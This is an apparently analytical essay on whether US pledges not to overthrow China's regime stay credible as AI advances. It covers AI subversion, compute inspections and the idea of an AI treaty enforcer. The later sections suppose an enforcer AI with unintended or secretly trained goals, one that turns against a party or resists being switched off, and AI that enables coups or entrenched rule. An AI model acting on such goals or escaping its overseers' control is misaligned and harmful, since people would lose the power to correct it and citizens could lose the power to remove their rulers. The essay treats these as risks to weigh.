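Near the end of Trump's first term, his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, urged the United States to induce change in China and suggested that regime change was possible or desirable. In January 2026 Trump's Pentagon took nearly the opposite position in its National Defense Strategy, which said the American goal is "not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them". CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* (2026) notes that American officials had given similar reassurances in private but not put them in recent strategy documents.

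The Pentagon wrote in the strategy that its aims in the region do "not require regime change or some other existential struggle", according to the German broadcaster DW. This is a weaker commitment than it may seem, because a government can believe that regime change is unnecessary and still welcome a chance to bring it about. Yet Jiang (2026), a commentator for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, told readers that the strategy "states outright" that America does not seek to topple China's regime. A scholar at the China Institute of International Studies was more careful, seeing a "significant softening" in the language but no sign that Washington had relaxed its efforts to contain China.

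Events elsewhere gave Beijing further reason for caution. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, points out that the Pentagon's new strategy rejected regime change coupled with nation-building, as in Iraq and Afghanistan. The capture of Venezuela's president the same month involved no occupation, so the Pentagon could treat it as consistent with the strategy. Five weeks after publishing the strategy, the United States joined Israel in the attack that killed Iran's supreme leader. China is far better armed than Venezuela or Iran, but a ruler who fears for his life would notice that Washington had objected mainly to rebuilding countries afterwards.

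Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Xi at Beijing summit agree on 'new vision' of China-US ties* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the two leaders agreed on a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability" to guide relations for "the next three years and beyond". Trump's term ends about two years and eight months after that meeting, so even the three-year period extends past his presidency. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on* (2026) includes no statement by him about China's political system.

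Beijing watches American elections for changes in policy. After Trump's party did badly in the midterms, Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, said the result had not changed the president's basic approach to China (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations on*, 2026). He may be right about Trump, but nobody can say whether a future president will keep that approach.

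A new president could drop the policy openly, as Pompeo's successors dropped his. A covert programme would be harder for Beijing to deal with, because American officials could keep repeating the pledge while breaking it. Kennedy did something like this in Cuba, where he refrained from invading but approved sabotage.

### How AI could weaken the promise

The official exchanges are on record. How advanced AI would affect them is still conjecture, but there are three reasons to expect it to make a survival guarantee harder to believe.

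One problem is the speed at which AI could advance. Scher and colleagues argue that once AI can do AI research by itself, it could produce systems far beyond human ability within months or a few years. They cite forecasters whose median dates for automated AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. A government that secretly reached that point first could gain a large advantage between one summit and the next, and the other side might find out too late to restart its own programme.

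The second reason is that overthrowing a government might become less destructive. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, war destroyed a fifth of the prize, and the bargain held unless the stronger side's chance of winning rose by more than 25 percentage points. If AI-assisted hacking and propaganda could bring down the regime while destroying only 5% of the prize, a rise of just over 5 points would be enough to break the bargain.

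Nobody has shown that AI could bring down a government as strong as China's in this way. Censors can block foreign messages, and clever propaganda may do little where people are fairly content. But the ruler has to consider what AI systems might be able to do in ten years, and he can't test them in advance.

Third, the ruler might not know whether the other side had broken its word. An invasion is obvious, but a protest movement might be the work of foreign agents, angry citizens or both. Suppose he is 90% sure that a foreign government is keeping its promise. He expects a 10% chance of serious unrest in a year if it is keeping the promise, and a 20% chance if it is secretly stirring up trouble. If serious unrest breaks out, he should still be about 82% sure that the promise is holding. That is too little evidence to accuse anyone, but enough doubt to make him nervous. A quiet year would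 raise his confidence only from 90% to 91%.

China and the United States already disagree about who is responsible for cyberattacks. According to the White House account reproduced by Pekingnology, Biden raised deep concerns in Lima about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. In the Chinese account, Xi held that no evidence supported such claims and that China was itself a victim. The two governments are therefore unlikely to agree on who started a rumour that brought crowds into the streets.

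Inspections would help much more with the first of these problems than with the other two. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can look for by tracing supply chains and electricity use. They can't inspect an official's intention to undermine a foreign regime. Scher and colleagues would have monitors check whether chips are training new systems or running existing ones, and would generally allow the second use. A government could therefore use permitted models for a propaganda campaign and still pass inspection. Inspectors might detect the campaign if they could read what the models wrote, but few governments would give foreigners that access.

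### What could support the promise?

The table compares several ways governments could back up a promise of survival and how far each would protect a ruler against the four ways of falling from power.

| Support | Foreign attack | Revolt with foreign help | Domestic revolt or coup | Prosecution after losing office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained nuclear forces | Yes, if enough would survive a first strike | Little | No | No |
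| Matched limits on computing | Partly, by preventing a sudden lead | Partly, by slowing new tools of subversion | No | No |
| Staged steps | Partly, if each step is small | Little | No | No |
| An outside guarantor | Yes, if it is strong enough and willing | Only if it acts against the foreign help | Only if it will fight for the regime | Only if it offers refuge |
| Retained domestic AI | Little | Partly | Partly, if its operators stay loyal | No |

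Nuclear forces are the strongest protection against invasion. Under Powell's condition, a bargain can survive any shift in the chance of winning if a war would destroy at least half of what is at stake. China would keep its warheads under an AI agreement, so this protection would last unless AI made it possible to disable them.

Warheads are much less useful against subversion. Xi has declared China's political system a red line, but a threat to start a nuclear war over hacked phones or hostile videos would be hard to believe, even if he could prove who was behind them.

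Matched limits on computing would reassure a ruler more than promises would, because he could check them. But a fixed limit would gradually permit more powerful AI because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing. They propose restricting research as well, and checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Finding a few researchers with a new idea is much harder than finding a building full of chips, so the ruler would again have to rely partly on trust.

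Scher and colleagues also want to phase in their agreement. This suits chips, which two governments could register and move into monitored buildings in matching batches. If one side stopped, the other could stop too, as Russia and Ukraine could when exchanging warheads for fuel by train. But if a secret project advanced suddenly halfway through, the side that had kept to the schedule would be exposed.

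A promise not to subvert a regime is also hard to divide into stages. Washington could begin with visible steps, such as cutting funds for broadcasts into China, but these would reveal little about what its intelligence agencies were doing. Cutting the funds would also deprive Chinese listeners of news.

No outside guarantor is strong enough to make both the United States and China keep their word. An international body might at least investigate suspected violations, but Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). A later president might accept such a body, and the incident channel the two governments have agreed to set up could give them some practice exchanging evidence. The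 ruler of a smaller country has better options, since if he fears one of the two powers he could seek protection from the other. He would then depend on that power's continued interest in protecting him, as Assad depended on Russia.

Of the five supports, only AI that the ruler keeps for use at home does much to protect him from a revolt or a coup without relying on a foreign army. It could help him spot foreign propaganda, watch his officers and find organisers before a protest grows. He also wouldn't have to trust a foreign government if he built the systems himself, but if he bought them abroad, he would have to wonder whether the seller had left a backdoor. Even with home-built systems, he would depend on the engineers who ran them.

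Of these supports, only a guarantor that took the ruler in would protect him from a court after he had lost office. The supports also leave China's leaders poorly protected against the danger they talk about most, an attempt from outside to change their system, which warheads and chip inspections do the least to prevent.

### Could an AI enforce the agreement?

In theory, an AI could enforce promises between states, which otherwise have no enforcer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at essentially all mental work, would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed description of almost any set of goals without error. AI-run institutions could then pursue those goals competently for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

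To keep a survival guarantee, an institution would have to preserve information, carry out the intentions behind it and prevent anyone from disrupting the work. Human institutions are bad at all of these over long periods. The US government, for example, had largely forgotten its 2003 bargain with Qaddafi by 2011. An AI with a complete record of the talks would not forget them or be replaced after an election, and it could apply the agreement to cases its drafters had not foreseen.

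No such institution exists, but Finnveden and colleagues claim that one is feasible. They treat whether it would be desirable as a separate question.

An enforcer's usefulness to a ruler would depend on its powers. An AI limited to monitoring compliance could read secret files and report only whether it had found a violation. This would ease a ruler's fear of inspectors, and the AI might find plans to subvert him, which ordinary inspectors could not. But intelligence agencies would be reluctant to open their files to it and could keep the most incriminating plans on paper.

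Monitoring alone would not stop a powerful state from breaking its promise. The AI would also need some means of punishment, such as control over both countries' data centres or weapons. The ruler would then be safe from the United States only because the AI protecting him was stronger, and he would have no defence if the AI turned against him.

### Who checks the enforcer?

Both governments would have to be sure that the AI would apply the agreement fairly, and with present methods they could not be. Scher and colleagues point out that an AI's behaviour emerges from training rather than being written line by line, and that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. If American and Chinese engineers built the AI together, each team might suspect the other of secretly training it to favour its own country. Even if both teams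 were honest, the AI might have goals that neither had intended.

The ruler would need to be much surer of such an enforcer than of an ordinary promise, because a guarantor powerful enough to save him from anyone could also remove him. In the earlier example, the plain deal was worth 5 less to him than racing. If a foreign promise would raise his chance of survival from 70% to 90% when kept, he would accept the deal if he thought the promise at least 25% likely to hold. If an AI enforcer offered the same protection but could cut his chance of survival to 20% by being disloyal, he would have to be about 79% sure of its loyalty.

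The ruler could ask for a way to switch the AI enforcer off. But if he can do that, perhaps the Americans can too, and the promise again depends on their good will. If switching it off requires both governments, neither can escape alone from an enforcer that has begun to favour the other. A more complicated arrangement could have several AI systems check one another, but systems trained by similar methods might share the same flaws, so agreement among them would prove less than it seemed to.

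Timing is also a problem. Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research. But an AI able to interpret a treaty, investigate two great powers and resist their attempts to corrupt it might have to be at least that capable. If so, a government that wanted such an AI to enforce a long halt would first have to build the kind of system the halt is meant to prevent. Weaker AI could still help inspectors analyse satellite images or chip records, but it could not replace the missing trust.

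### A ruler nobody can remove

If AI made a survival guarantee reliable enough for a ruler to believe, his subjects could be worse off. Scher and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Davidson and co-authors among others, warn that AI used for repression may allow extreme concentrations of power. If AI let a ruler rely on fewer police and soldiers, their refusal to follow orders would threaten him less.

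The same change could help someone else take power from him. Officers planning a coup usually have to win over soldiers, any of whom might reveal the plot. If AI systems ran much of the army and police, a small group that controlled those systems might need far fewer accomplices. A foreign promise to respect the country's "system" could then protect the people who had seized power.

Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention, ageing and death, and changes that favour new values among the past sources of instability. A believable survival guarantee would remove much of the danger of foreign intervention. AI policing could deal with most revolts and coups. The ruler would still die, but an AI-run institution might keep carrying out his wishes and could suppress new ideas that threatened them.

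Removing several dangers at once could prolong a regime's survival much more than removing any one of them. Suppose a regime has a 3% chance each year of falling to foreign action and a 3% chance of falling to its own people. On average it would last about 17 years. A perfect guarantee against foreign action would extend that to about 33 years, and AI that cut the domestic risk to 0.1% would, on its own, extend it to about 32. Together they would extend it to about 1,000 years. These figures are made up, and no real regime faces constant risks for centuries, but they show why a guarantee that looks tolerable today might not be tolerable alongside advanced AI.

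This is a strong reason to keep a promise not to attack separate from any promise to keep a ruler in control at home. A foreign government could promise not to attack while refusing to supply him with AI for policing or to relax limits on chips for his security services. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would create some pathways to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is riskier. An agreement that halted the development of more capable AI might well slow the development of AI for policing too, but exemptions for a ruler's police would undo some of that benefit.

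Negotiators could also make the promise temporary, for instance by having it lapse when the limits on AI end. A ruler would value a temporary promise less because he would know when he would be at risk again. A permanent promise would bind people who had no say in it. If AI had meanwhile made the regime impossible for its own citizens to overthrow, foreigners who later regretted the promise might no longer be able to help anyone by breaking it.
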